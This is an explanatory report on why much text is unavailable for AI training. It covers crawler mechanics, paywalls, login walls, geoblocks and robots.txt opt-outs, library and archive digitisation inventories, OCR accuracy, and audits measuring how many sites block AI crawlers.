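# Archives behind paywalls, login walls and geoblocks: what AI developers cannot train on, and how they get access

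## How training text is collected, and what keeps a crawler out

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text. Its developer collects a very large body of writing, called the training corpus, and adjusts the model until it predicts each next piece of that writing well. Developers call this first stage pretraining. It uses far more text than the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions. Developers measure the corpus in tokens, the units in which models read text. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

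Most of a training corpus usually comes from the public web, where a program can copy billions of pages without an account or a contract. Much other writing is in subscriber-only newspaper archives, on platforms that require an account, or on paper in libraries, and whether a developer can get it depends on the specific barrier.

### From a link to a corpus

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. It starts from a list of addresses, requests each page, stores what the server sends back and adds any new links it finds to the list. The best-documented crawler is CCBot, run by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2007 and gives the copies away. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, CCBot draws candidate pages from a central database, sorts them by website and distributes them to a set of machines. It waits a few seconds between requests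 to the same site and slows down when a server returns errors. It also takes only a random subset of most sites, so a page can be missing from Common Crawl even if nothing blocked the crawler.

Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that CCBot, its crawler, saved 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts between 2 and 18 June, and that 479 million of the addresses were new to it. Common Crawl publishes each crawl as raw pages, metadata and plain text. In June, the compressed raw pages came to 82.68 tebibytes and the compressed plain text to 5.69. Common Crawl stores failed requests separately, and these are useful evidence of what blocks a crawler.

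Developers then clean the text by removing menus and duplicates and running automatic quality filters, some of which are crude. Mozilla (2024), the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, describes one popular method that deletes any page containing a word from a list of obscenities.

Common Crawl became the usual starting point for training data because it is free and very large. Mozilla examined 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% had trained on it. It supplied over 80% of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3. These figures are old, and nobody outside the companies can update them properly because the leading developers now disclose little about their data. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own training crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which face much the same obstacles as Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot.

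*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. This probably makes older and access-restricted human writing more attractive to developers than its volume alone would suggest.

### What a crawler receives at each barrier

Text that exists only on paper has no web address, so a crawler can't collect it and has no record of missing it. This is true even when the copyright has expired. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* that many public-domain books have never been digitised, and that the titles of some are unknown. The New York Public Library estimates that around 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the public domain because no one renewed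 their copyright, but no one has worked out which books they are.

Scanning produces only a picture of the page. Until someone runs optical character recognition (software that turns pictures of letters into characters) on the scan, a crawler receives an image file, or a viewer page with a title and navigation buttons. A collection's digitisation backlog includes scans without machine-readable text as well as unscanned paper.

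Some digital collections can be read only in a library's reading room. Legal deposit, which requires publishers to give a national library a copy of what they publish, brings in many recent copyrighted works, and the library may restrict the digital ones to its own terminals. A crawler can then collect only the catalogue entry. Google Books is less restricted. Google worked with libraries to scan a large portion of the world's digitised books, and people can read some of them online, but Baack and colleagues note that nobody can get unrestricted bulk access even to all the volumes Google believes are in the public domain. Organisations that obtain copies often have to sign agreements limiting how they use them.

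At a hard paywall, the server sends the full article only to verified subscribers. Everyone else gets a headline, perhaps an opening paragraph, and an offer to subscribe. The server usually marks this response as a success, so the crawler stores the teaser as if it were the full article. A corpus can therefore contain thousands of addresses from a newspaper but hardly any of its journalism, and counting the addresses will not show this.

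With a soft paywall, the server sends the whole article, and a script in the reader's browser then hides it. CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, does not run scripts. When Nayak (2025), in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list about paywalled sites, Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl replied that the crawler never tries to log in, never sends cookies, and cannot detect a soft paywall. Unless the site blocks CCBot by other means, the crawler saves the full text, which is one way subscriber articles end up in public crawls. Crawlers that do not run scripts may also receive an almost empty page from sites that assemble their pages in the browser.

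A login wall shows content only to people with a paid or free account, so a crawler receives the sign-in form instead. Cleaning tends to remove these forms. Visokay and colleagues, for instance, kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which removes login pages along with menus.

A geoblock refuses visitors whose internet address is outside a permitted country. CCBot uses a short published list of addresses, which in November 2024 had 21 IPv4 addresses and one block of IPv6 addresses. If those addresses are outside the country an archive permits, CCBot receives an error code or a notice that the material is unavailable. Readers inside the country see a free public archive and may not realise that it is closed to everyone else.

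The last barrier, robots.txt, depends on the crawler's cooperation. It is a small text file in which a site's owner lists crawlers by name and asks them to stay away from some or all of the site. A crawler complies only if its operator has programmed it to. *RFC 9309*, from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, states that crawlers "are requested to honor" these rules and that the rules are not a form of access authorization. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, does comply, and the organization's database marks the address as disallowed. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found that 41.3% of the sites it tracks disallow CCBot.

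Until this autumn, a site owner who wanted to keep text out of training had to name every developer's crawler separately. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to honour a shared opt-out, a signal that the owner's content may not be used for AI training. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that the other three companies made the same promise. To opt out, the owner adds a robots.txt rule that disallows the site for a made-up crawler name, `__usage_ai-training`, as Search Engine World explains. The signal is voluntary. OpenAI expects to implement it "in the coming months", while Anthropic has begun to recognise it but gives priority to any rule that names ClaudeBot directly.

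### A request, a refusal and a prohibition

A robots.txt rule is a request, while a password check or a geoblock is a technical barrier because the server withholds the text. Copyright and contract can prohibit copying but do not affect what the server sends. Any of these can exist without the others, and measurements suggest they often do.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested how far sites' robots.txt rules overlap with their technical barriers. In October 2026, the researchers fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites, first as an ordinary browser and then with only the name changed to that of an AI crawler. Training crawlers were disallowed in robots.txt on 13% of the sites, while servers refused requests under the names GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot on 25 to 28%. Across all the AI names tested, most refusals were code 403 ("forbidden"), and 3.9% were demands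 for payment (code 402). Of the sites that asked AI companies' live-lookup tools to stay away, 62% still served them the page.

The 25 to 28% refusal rate is probably too high for the real crawlers. Chen and colleagues only imitated the companies' crawlers, and many servers check whether a visitor calling itself ClaudeBot comes from one of Anthropic's addresses. When the researchers used Anthropic's real lookup tool to request pages that their imitation of it had been denied, the tool received 77% of them. They did not run this check on a training crawler, so the true refusal rate for training crawlers is unknown.

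*Web Crawl Refusals* (Ansar, Sperotto and Holz, 2025) searched the failed requests from Common Crawl's November and December 2023 crawl for the wording of block pages, counting only sites whose robots.txt files allowed its crawler, CCBot. About 800,000 sites, or 1.68% of the total, had explicitly refused it. About 70% of these used the same security software, ModSecurity, and 92% of that group were hosted by one conglomerate, Newfold Digital. A single rule at one company thus blocked CCBot from more than half a million sites, and it seems unlikely that many of their owners had made any decision about crawlers.

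Intermediaries have since taken a larger role in blocking crawlers. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Site owners might welcome this because AI companies' crawlers send them few visitors for the pages they fetch. The paper cites Cloudflare's figures for mid-2025, when Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with about 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and about 73,000 for Anthropic's.

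"Developers cannot train on that text" can mean three things. The text may be out of reach, like a public-domain book that nobody has scanned or an article behind a hard paywall. Any crawler may be able to fetch the text but the owner objects, as with a freely readable news site that disallows GPTBot. Or the page may be open and the owner may have said nothing, but copying it may still be unlawful, depending on the country and the use, because putting a text online does not give up the copyright. A shadow library, a website that distributes copyrighted books and papers without permission, is a clear example of text that is easy to reach but legally risky to copy.

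Even specialists confuse datasets that anyone can download with datasets whose contents anyone may lawfully reuse. Baack and colleagues draw this distinction and observe that many people think Dolma, a large corpus from the research institute AI2, is openly licensed. The collection as a whole has an open licence, but not all the texts inside it do.

### One newspaper, three issues

Copyright in a 1900 issue of an American newspaper has expired, so anyone in the United States may copy it, but a crawler may still be unable to collect its text. If the issue survives only as a bound volume, there is nothing online to crawl. If a library has photographed it but has not converted the images to text, the crawler gets only pictures. If a database company has produced clean text and sells access to universities, a hard paywall blocks the crawler.

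The 1980 issue is on microfilm, a reel of tiny photographs that readers view through a machine in a library, so no crawler can reach it. If the publisher complied with the formalities of the time, the copyright lasts 95 years, until the end of 2075. Freelance writers and news agencies may own parts of the issue. A developer who wants the text would have to scan the film and may well need permission, possibly from several owners.

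An article published today is machine-readable from the start, and the newspaper's home page links to it. Only measures the publisher has chosen, such as a paywall, a robots.txt rule or a block at the server, keep crawlers away. The New York Times also put a legal notice in its robots.txt file. The notice, which Business Insider quoted in 2024, prohibits automated scraping without written permission and lists the development of large language models among the forbidden uses.

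Paying for scanning would make the 1900 issue available. Today's article needs only a licence from the publisher, while the 1980 reel needs both a licence and digitising.

### Training and live retrieval

Chatbots also read the web while they answer questions, and they face the same barriers. In training, the developer copies text in advance and uses it to change the model's internal parameters, so the effect remains even if the original page later disappears. In retrieval, software fetches a page while the user waits, and the model uses it for that answer without changing its parameters. A chatbot that quotes this morning's newspaper has almost certainly retrieved the article, so the quotation is not evidence that the newspaper is in its training corpus.

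OpenAI and Anthropic use different robots for different purposes. OpenAI's GPTBot collects text for training, OAI-SearchBot builds the search index, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages to answer users' questions. Anthropic's equivalents are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. A site owner can admit one robot and block another. Outside the most popular sites, many owners appear to do so, or their providers do it for them. Chen and colleagues found refusal rates on these less-visited sites of 20 to 22% for training crawlers and 8 to 11% for live fetchers.

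Crawling for training is not fully separate from crawling for other purposes. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts its requests. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, the company may use one crawl for both training and search. According to Rijo, Google's new training opt-out will also cover the pages that its Gemini models consult for live answers.

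Blocking a crawler does not remove text that a company already holds. Anthropic says a rule against ClaudeBot excludes a site's future material from its training datasets. Blocking can also be slow to affect retrieval. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, a paper from May 2026, reports an experiment in which researchers took some of their own websites offline and closed others to crawlers through robots.txt. Of the 18 chatbots they could match to a crawler name, 12 kept returning content from both groups of sites, perhaps because search indexes had stored it before the change.

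## Inventories: what libraries, archives and subscription databases hold that crawlers cannot reach

Most estimates of how much text crawlers cannot reach come from the institutions that hold it. Libraries and archives count their collections for purposes such as planning storage or reporting to a ministry, and they use different units, including pages, documents, issues and cubic feet of boxes. The totals are rough, but the scanned share is usually so small that more exact totals would make little difference.

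### The scanned share

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) keeps the permanent records of the federal government. According to NARA's *Record Group Explorer*, it had 462,469,885 scans online in April 2026, or 3.78% of an estimated 12.2 billion pages of text. The scans are a count of files in the online catalogue, while NARA estimates the pages by multiplying the volume of its records by an average of 2,500 pages per cubic foot. If the true average were 2,000, the share would be 4.7%. NARA's *About the National Archives*, from the same month, lists 500 million digitised pages and 13.5 billion pieces of paper, which gives almost the same share.

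NARA is scanning faster than it used to. It had 150 million pages online in 2021 and 455 million in 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026). NARA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* sets targets of 500 million for 2026 and 750 million for 2030, which means about 62 million more pages a year. At that pace, scanning the paper it already holds would take nearly two centuries. The scanned share is rising, but the number of unscanned pages is still growing because NARA keeps receiving paper. In 2024 it took in 88,498 cubic feet of non-digital records, about 220 million pages by its own conversion factor, although some of that was probably film and photographs.

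The British Library does not seem to have a settled count of its newspaper pages. McKernan (2021, *Free newspapers*), who was working on the library's news collections at the time, put the total at 450 million. Fleming (2019) put it at 800 million, describing the collection when most of it was still at Colindale in north London. The British Newspaper Archive, a commercial website that publishes scans of the collection, reached 100 million pages in February 2026 (O'Halloran, 2026, *The British Newspaper Archive reaches 100 million pages*). That is 22% of McKernan's total and 12.5% of Fleming's.

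Judging by issues rather than pages, the scanned share is probably nearer an eighth than a quarter, unless the two organisations count issues differently. O'Halloran, a curator at the library, says that it holds over 60 million issues. The website has about 7 million, according to Genealogy à la carte's *FindMyPast opens newspaper archive for free to celebrate 100-million-page milestone* (2026), so roughly 12% have been scanned. The website's issues average 14 pages. The library's would average 13 if the larger page total were right, but only 7.5 if the smaller one were.

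The remaining newspapers may also be harder to scan. McKernan explains that the company behind the website worked mostly from microfilm, which is much faster to scan than paper but covered only about a third of the collection. Many worthwhile titles were left out because they had never been filmed and were often in poor condition. Fleming classed 15% of the collection as unusable and a further 19% as at risk. Family Tree (2025) reported in June that a renewed contract would add an estimated 70 million pages over five years. At that rate, 14 million a year, scanning the rest of the collection would take 25 years on the smaller total and 50 on the larger.

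Britain's government archive has put over 5% of its records online, according to The National Archives' *What's online*. Commercial partners host many of the popular ones on their websites and usually charge for access. These include the censuses from 1841 to 1921 and the records of First World War soldiers.

Figures for Europe as a whole are weaker. *Report on ENUMERATE Core Survey 4* (Nauta, van den Heuvel and Teunisse, 2017) covers close to 1,000 museums, libraries and archives in 28 countries, which responded between May and July 2017. On average, they had digitised 22% of their collections, still wanted to digitise 54%, and saw no need to digitise 24%. In the three earlier rounds, starting in 2011, the digitised share was 20%, 17% and 23%, so the surveys show little progress over six years.

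The ENUMERATE survey covers paintings, natural specimens and films as well as text, and a different set of institutions answered each time. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that critics suspected the respondents of being further ahead with digitisation than average. *Digital reproduction of analogue collections*, from Europeana, the EU-funded portal for digitised heritage, puts the digitised share at 16% in the same 2017 survey, using unweighted answers. An unweighted average can mislead because digital collections are concentrated in a few institutions. A British audit reported by Jing Daily Culture, a trade publication, found that 10% of institutions held 80% of the country's digital collections.

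European governments have set digitisation targets, but these targets provide little information about text. The European Commission's *The Future of Europe's Past* (2025) draws on a survey of 26 member states and concludes that the targets for 2025 and 2030 remain "significantly out of reach". Much of the programme concerns 3D scans of monuments and heritage at risk. Only seven countries had strategies covering under-digitised collections, which include old manuscripts and maps.

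Norway is the exception, as its national library has scanned nearly every Norwegian-language book and about 85% of all newspapers published there (de la Rosa, Mikhailov et al., *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, 2025). It could do this because legal deposit had brought nearly everything into one institution and the country's output is small. De la Rosa and colleagues prepared 18.1 billion words of protected books and 9.0 billion words of protected newspapers for training. But paywalled articles had not been deposited, and some older scans had produced text too poor to use, so the researchers had to make separate agreements with broadcasters and newspaper groups to fill these gaps.

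### From a scan to usable text

Turning a photograph of a page into text takes several steps, and each can go wrong. The software separates ink from paper, divides the page into blocks and lines, determines their reading order, and then identifies the characters. Newspapers are difficult because they have many narrow columns. If the software reads straight across two of them, every word may be correct but the sentences will be nonsense. Old typefaces cause other errors. Until about 1800, English printers used a long form of the letter s that looks like an f, so the software may read "past" as "paft". Faded ink, damaged paper and blurred microfilm make all these errors more likely.

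*Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness* (2009), by Simon Tanner, Trevor Muñoz and Pich Hemy Ros, measured how accurately software had transcribed two British Library newspaper collections. The software got 83.6% of characters and 78% of words right in the nineteenth-century newspapers, and 75.6% of characters and 65% of words right in the Burney Collection, which consists mostly of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century newspapers. Without common words such as "the", word accuracy fell to 68.4% for the nineteenth-century papers and 48.4% for the Burney Collection. The software was least accurate on names and technical terms, which carry most of the information.

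These errors probably cluster, leaving some passages nearly clean and others close to gibberish. If each character had an independent 83.6% chance of being right, only about 41% of five-letter words would be correct, far below the 78% that Tanner and colleagues found. A developer could keep the good passages and discard the rest, but this would tend to remove the oldest and most damaged material.

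Imperfect text can still be useful. *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues, 2021) reports that several small language models trained on 47,685 digitised British Library books generally improved results on tasks involving text of the same period. This is limited evidence for today's chatbots, which are thousands of times larger and have to write text as well as analyse it.

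Character recognition has also improved much since 2009. British Library staff write on the library's *Digital scholarship blog* that a transcription project they put on hold in 2019 could probably now produce good transcriptions, thanks to the character recognition built into AI chatbots. NARA and the genealogy organisation FamilySearch have added AI-extracted text for more than 2.3 million pages of pension files from the American Revolutionary War. The error rates above were measured on text that libraries already have, so they are a poor guide to what a developer could get by running new software over the same images. A developer who can obtain only the existing text has to work with its errors.

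Institutions that have scanned a lot may not have machine-readable text for all of it. NARA reports that 88% of its digitised pages in PDF files now have character recognition. European national libraries do not yet have a joint list of what they could supply in bulk. In July 2026, CENL, an association of these libraries, invited each of them to describe its text datasets and how AI models relate to them (*Text Datasets and AI Models*, 2026). It plans to use the answers in a white paper.

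### Old newspapers behind a subscription

Most of the British Library's scanned newspapers are on a subscription website, and the copyright on many has expired. In 2010 the library made a deal with a family history company now called Findmypast. Under the terms McKernan describes, the library lent its newspapers, and the company scanned them, produced the text, sold subscriptions and gave the library a copy of the files for preservation. The company chose what to scan, obtained licences for newspapers still in copyright, and owned the text data.

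This is how public-domain text can end up behind a hard paywall. The company can charge for an 1850 newspaper without owning the copyright because it owns the only convenient copy. Anyone who wants to avoid paying must go to the library or scan the paper again. In return, the library got tens of millions of scanned pages without funding the scanning, and subscriptions paid for the next batch. A free archive would probably have been much smaller.

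The UK National Archives also digitised most of its online documents with commercial or other partners. *TNA on digitized information* (2011), a post on the blog Anglo-Celtic Connections, published the archive's answer to a freedom of information request, which put the share at 75.7% of the 80 million documents then online. Census records made up 27.2% of the total. Family historians will pay for lists of names, and that demand has shaped which records are digitised, since parish disputes and committee minutes attract fewer subscribers.

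The British Library later renegotiated, and the new terms let it digitise some titles itself, make them free to read and publish their text as data. Its *Free to view online newspapers* (2021) announced one million free pages, with a million more each year for the next four years. If the library kept to that plan, about 5% of the pages now on the website are free. But readers must register to open them, so a login wall still stops crawlers.

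McKernan explains that the library is deliberately cautious and treats a newspaper as safely out of copyright only after 140 years. An issue from 1900 will not reach that age until 2040, although an American newspaper from the same date has been in the public domain for decades. The company can sell access to later issues under licence, as it does with the *Daily Mirror* up to 2000.

O'Halloran notes that registered readers can use the whole website for free on the library's computers, and that many public libraries also offer free access. This helps historians, but a developer could not collect millions of pages this way.

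### Scholarly journals

Unlike old newspapers, nearly all recent paywalled research articles are already clean digital text. In *The State of OA* (2018), Heather Piwowar and colleagues estimated that at least 28% of the scholarly literature was free to read, as were 45% of articles published in 2015. The open share has probably risen since, because more funders now require open publication, but the older literature remains mostly closed.

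A crawler usually gets only the title and abstract of a paywalled article, from the publisher's public page. It can miss open articles too, because many are PDFs and web crawls mainly collect ordinary web pages. Training sets therefore lack some scientific text that isn't behind a paywall. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) ran into this when they assembled *Common Corpus*, about two trillion tokens of openly licensed and public-domain text. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for papers under three open licences and followed the links to the PDFs, which gave them full papers where a general crawl often has only abstracts.

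A university subscription covers most of the closed articles, but the access is typically for staff and students to read. Publishers' contracts and download limits usually prevent anyone from copying a whole database.

### Reading rooms and national borders

National libraries receive a large amount of digital text under legal deposit that they can show only on their premises. The British Library held an estimated 170 million items in 2023, along with more than 20 billion pages of UK web content, according to its report *Knowledge Matters* (2023). Its digital collection grew from 0.49 petabytes in 2013 to 2.95 petabytes in 2023. For comparison, Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl saved 2.1 billion pages from the whole world. The library's page count is higher partly because its archive contains many copies of the same pages from different dates. But some of those pages have since vanished from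 the live web, and crawlers can no longer collect them.

A cyber-attack on the British Library in October 2023 disrupted this kind of access for more than a year. The library's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025) reports that readers regained access to electronic books and journal articles in March 2025, but only at the premises of the other libraries that share the deposit system. The UK Web Archive was still unavailable to readers when the library published the report that July, although staff had continued to collect websites.

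Privacy keeps other collections closed. NARA says that its records often include personal information that the public may not see, and that complex requests for access can take up to eight years because staff have to review and redact the documents. By 2025, NARA had digitised 5.4 million of a planned 70 million pages at the Clinton presidential library, and 348,000 of 50 million at the George W. Bush library. Some of this text would remain closed even if NARA scanned all of it.

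Other collections are geoblocked. Norway's national library lets anyone with a Norwegian internet address read most Norwegian books published up to the early 2000s for free, including those in copyright. Kopinor, which represents rights holders, licenses this use for a fee. Readers outside Norway can generally see only the older books.

HathiTrust, a digital library run by a group of mostly American universities, shows some foreign books in full only to visitors in the United States, because the copyright has expired there but may continue in the country of publication. A crawler in the United States would pass this location check, but the viewer displays one page at a time, and for many volumes only people at member institutions can download the complete book. Passing the check also does not settle whether a developer may lawfully use an American address to collect the text.

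### The price of copies

Anyone can usually order copies of unscanned paper records. NARA says most of its holdings are accessible only in its research rooms or by ordering copies. Archives tend to charge by the page, at prices that suit a family historian who needs a dozen pages.

Copying a million pages at an illustrative 50 cents each would cost $500,000. A typed page of 300 words is about 400 tokens, so typed records would cost $1,250 per million tokens. A newspaper page of 3,000 words would lower that to $125 at the same fee. A trillion tokens of typed records would cost $1.25 billion, and copying everything on NARA's shelves would cost about $6 billion. These figures exclude the cost of correcting the text and checking who owns the rights.

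Paying copying fees is an impractical way to build a large training corpus. A developer who wanted an archive's paper holdings would have to arrange bulk scanning, as Findmypast did, and that is limited by equipment and staff as much as by money. Findmypast expects to take three to four years to raise its scanning studio's output by over 60% for paper and over 80% for microfilm, according to a company statement in Scottish GENES's *FindmyPast doubles British Newspaper Archive digitisation capacity* (2026).

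### How big is the locked stock?

Institutions rarely count words, so any total in tokens depends on assumptions about how much text a page or book contains. The table below assumes 100 to 300 words for a page of government records, since many are forms or short letters, and 2,000 to 5,000 for a newspaper page. For books, it starts from Google's 2010 estimate that about 130 million had been published, counting editions separately. The protected Norwegian books average 37,000 words, and the nineteenth-century British Library books that Hosseini and colleagues used average about 107,000.

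| Body of text | Trillions of tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Protected Norwegian books and newspapers | 0.035 | Word counts from de la Rosa and colleagues |
| Common Corpus | 2 | Count by Langlais and colleagues |
| All paper at the US National Archives | 1.6–4.9 | Page estimate from NARA |
| All British Library newspapers | 1.2–5.3 | 450 to 800 million pages |
| All books ever published | 6–18 | Google's 2010 estimate |
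| Training sets of several leading models documented by 2025 | 14–36 | Langlais and colleagues |
| Usable public text written by people | 300 (range 100–1,000) | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, a research group that forecasts trends in AI. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues there predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. That forecast is best read as a prediction about one narrow kind of text. Their 2024 revision estimates the stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, and forecasts that developers will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date moved mainly because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages worked as well as hand-picked sources, and that a model could usefully train on the same text several times.

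The American records, the British newspapers and all the world's books would together come to roughly 9 to 29 trillion tokens, which is about the size of one recent training set, or 3 to 10% of Epoch AI's central estimate for public text. The total amount of text that crawlers cannot reach is larger, because these inventories omit other countries' archives. They also omit private messages and posts behind login walls, which probably contain far more text than libraries do. But the figure for books includes millions that Google and others have already scanned. The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even then, opening every library would delay a shortage of text by a few years at most.

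The better argument for wanting this material is that it differs from what developers already have. Langlais and colleagues compared their corpus with the 1,000 largest websites in FineWeb, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl, and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. They describe it as a paradox that major sources of open text are barely visible online. Different text may not improve a model, though, and page counts cannot show whether it would. De la Rosa and colleagues assembled the Norwegian books and newspapers to test this by training models with and without them.

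### The languages and periods with the least

The shortage is worst for languages with little text online and few institutions that can afford scanning. Common Corpus deliberately includes many languages, but only nine of them reach 10 billion tokens. Its books and periodicals are mostly in European languages, with small amounts of Arabic, Bengali, Persian and Urdu. This is partly because Langlais and colleagues took heritage material only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, where they could check the copyright rules. They would therefore have missed what libraries in Dhaka or Lahore hold.

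Findmypast plans to use its larger studio to digitise South Asian and Commonwealth newspapers held by the British Library, and says Bangladesh and Sri Lanka will be covered for the first time. The company's description emphasises early English-language titles, so the newspapers would give a training corpus more English text about South Asia than text in Bengali or Sinhala.

Freely available English text is thinnest from about 1930 to the mid-1990s. Earlier American books and newspapers are out of copyright, so a library that scans them can give the text away. Publishers began putting their work on the web in the mid-1990s. Text from the decades between is often both in copyright and on paper or microfilm, so, like the 1980 newspaper, it needs a licence as well as scanning. In Britain the gap starts earlier, in the 1880s, wherever a library follows the 140-year rule. The books that Hosseini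 and colleagues used stop at 1900. A model trained only on freely available text would learn much of what it learns about the twentieth century from later writing.

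## Audits of the web: how much is closing, and how paywalled articles still enter public crawls

Researchers use audits to measure how much of the web is closing to crawlers, whereas library inventories mostly cover writing that never reached the web. In an audit, they start with the websites behind a training corpus, read the rules each site sets for crawlers, and estimate how much of that corpus a developer could still collect while obeying those rules.

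### How an audit works

The best-known audit, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), covers three public corpora derived from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Each draws on between 16 and 45 million domains, so the researchers worked with samples. One sample combined the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens to each corpus, about 3,950 in all after removing duplicates. The other was 10,000 domains chosen at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three. Annotators hand-labelled every site in the first sample and 2,000 in the second, noting each site's purpose and whether it had advertising or a paywall.

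To see how the rules had changed, the researchers collected monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages. The copies ran from January 2016 to April 2024, and the researchers sorted them by strictness, from no restrictions to a complete ban.

They then weighted each site by its tokens, which can change the result a lot. Suppose a corpus has 50 million tokens from one newspaper and 50,000 from each of 1,000 blogs. If only the newspaper bans crawlers, about 0.1% of the sites have closed, but the newspaper supplied half the tokens.

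Longpre and colleagues counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt file completely banned at least one crawler from a list covering five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. All the tokens from a site that banned only OpenAI therefore counted as restricted, although Google could still crawl it. The tokens were already in the corpora, one of which, C4, dates from 2019, so the restricted share is an estimate of what a developer would lose by collecting the same sites again under the new rules.

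### The first wave, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI published GPTBot's name in August 2023, along with instructions for blocking it. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted almost 125,000 sites with a rule for GPTBot that month and 578,000 by November.

Longpre and colleagues found that the restricted share of tokens in the three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year. News sites changed most, with the restricted share of their tokens in the sample of largest sites rising from 3% to nearly 45%.

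The bans were uneven because a robots.txt file has to name each crawler. The largest C4 sites banned OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of their tokens, Anthropic's from 13.3%, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta's from 4.1%. Some owners also used the wrong name. Anthropic told the researchers that "anthropic-ai" and "Claude-Web" were not its crawlers, but 4.5% of sites banned at least one of them without banning its ClaudeBot crawler.

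Terms of service were much stricter than robots.txt files. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms prohibited crawling or AI use, as did slightly over half of the tokens in each of the other two corpora. Most crawlers cannot read such terms, so these bans have little effect unless an owner goes to court. A site's terms and its robots.txt file often conflicted, and some sites that prohibited crawling in their terms had no robots.txt file.

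The researchers forecast that a further 2 to 4% of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025. Most later audits count sites instead of tokens, so their results cannot be compared directly with this forecast.

### Audits since 2025

The newer audits differ mainly in which sites they sample. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares reputable news sites with misinformation sites. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a count by BuzzStream, a digital PR company. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of startups backed by the investor Y Combinator. The researchers run a company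 that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest, but they fixed their method before collecting the data.

| Sites sampled | Date | Share blocking | Crawlers counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 569 business-software and finance startups | October 2026 | 3.2% | Any of seven training crawlers | Mehri and colleagues |
| Random sites from three training corpora | April 2024 | 3.4% | Any on the researchers' list | Longpre and colleagues |
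| Million most visited sites | September 2025 | 10.6% | GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Thousand most visited sites | September 2025 | 25.2% | GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Top 2,000 sites in each training corpus | April 2024 | 26.5% | Any on the researchers' list | Longpre and colleagues |
| 3,668 news outlets of all kinds | September 2025 | 34.2% | GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
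| 3,179 reputable news sites | 2025 | 60.0% | Any of 63 AI crawlers | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Almost 100 top British and American news sites | January 2026 | 79% | Any of six training crawlers | Tobitt |

News publishers sell their text, so they have more reason to block AI crawlers than startups, which want to be found and whose sites are mostly marketing and documentation. A claim that "a third of the web" or "80% of sites" blocks AI therefore means little without a description of the sites sampled.

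Even audits of similar samples disagree. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, cites an August 2024 study in which 35.7% of the top 1,000 websites blocked GPTBot, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found 25.2% a year later. The gap may reflect how the sites were chosen, since it seems unlikely that a hundred large sites dropped their bans. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took their list from the browsing of Chrome users, and a fifth of its top thousand are adult sites, which other rankings may omit.

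Blocking among large news publishers is still rising. In February 2024, Press Gazette, the trade publication Tobitt writes for, found that 61 of the 106 biggest British and American news sites, or 58%, blocked at least one AI crawler. The 79% figure for January 2026 covers only training crawlers. According to Search Engine Journal, 75% of the publishers in the January count blocked Common Crawl's crawler, more than any other. Another 72% blocked "anthropic-ai", a name Anthropic has disowned, while 69% blocked ClaudeBot, the name it uses, and 62% blocked GPTBot.

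Bouchaud and Ramaciotti made one estimate in tokens, by sampling pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text filtered from Common Crawl, and checking the crawling rule for each exact address. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had banned Common Crawl's crawler from by August 2025. Longpre and colleagues had put the equivalent figure for the largest C4 sites at 13.3% in April 2024. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that sites kept closing pages to crawlers after the first wave.

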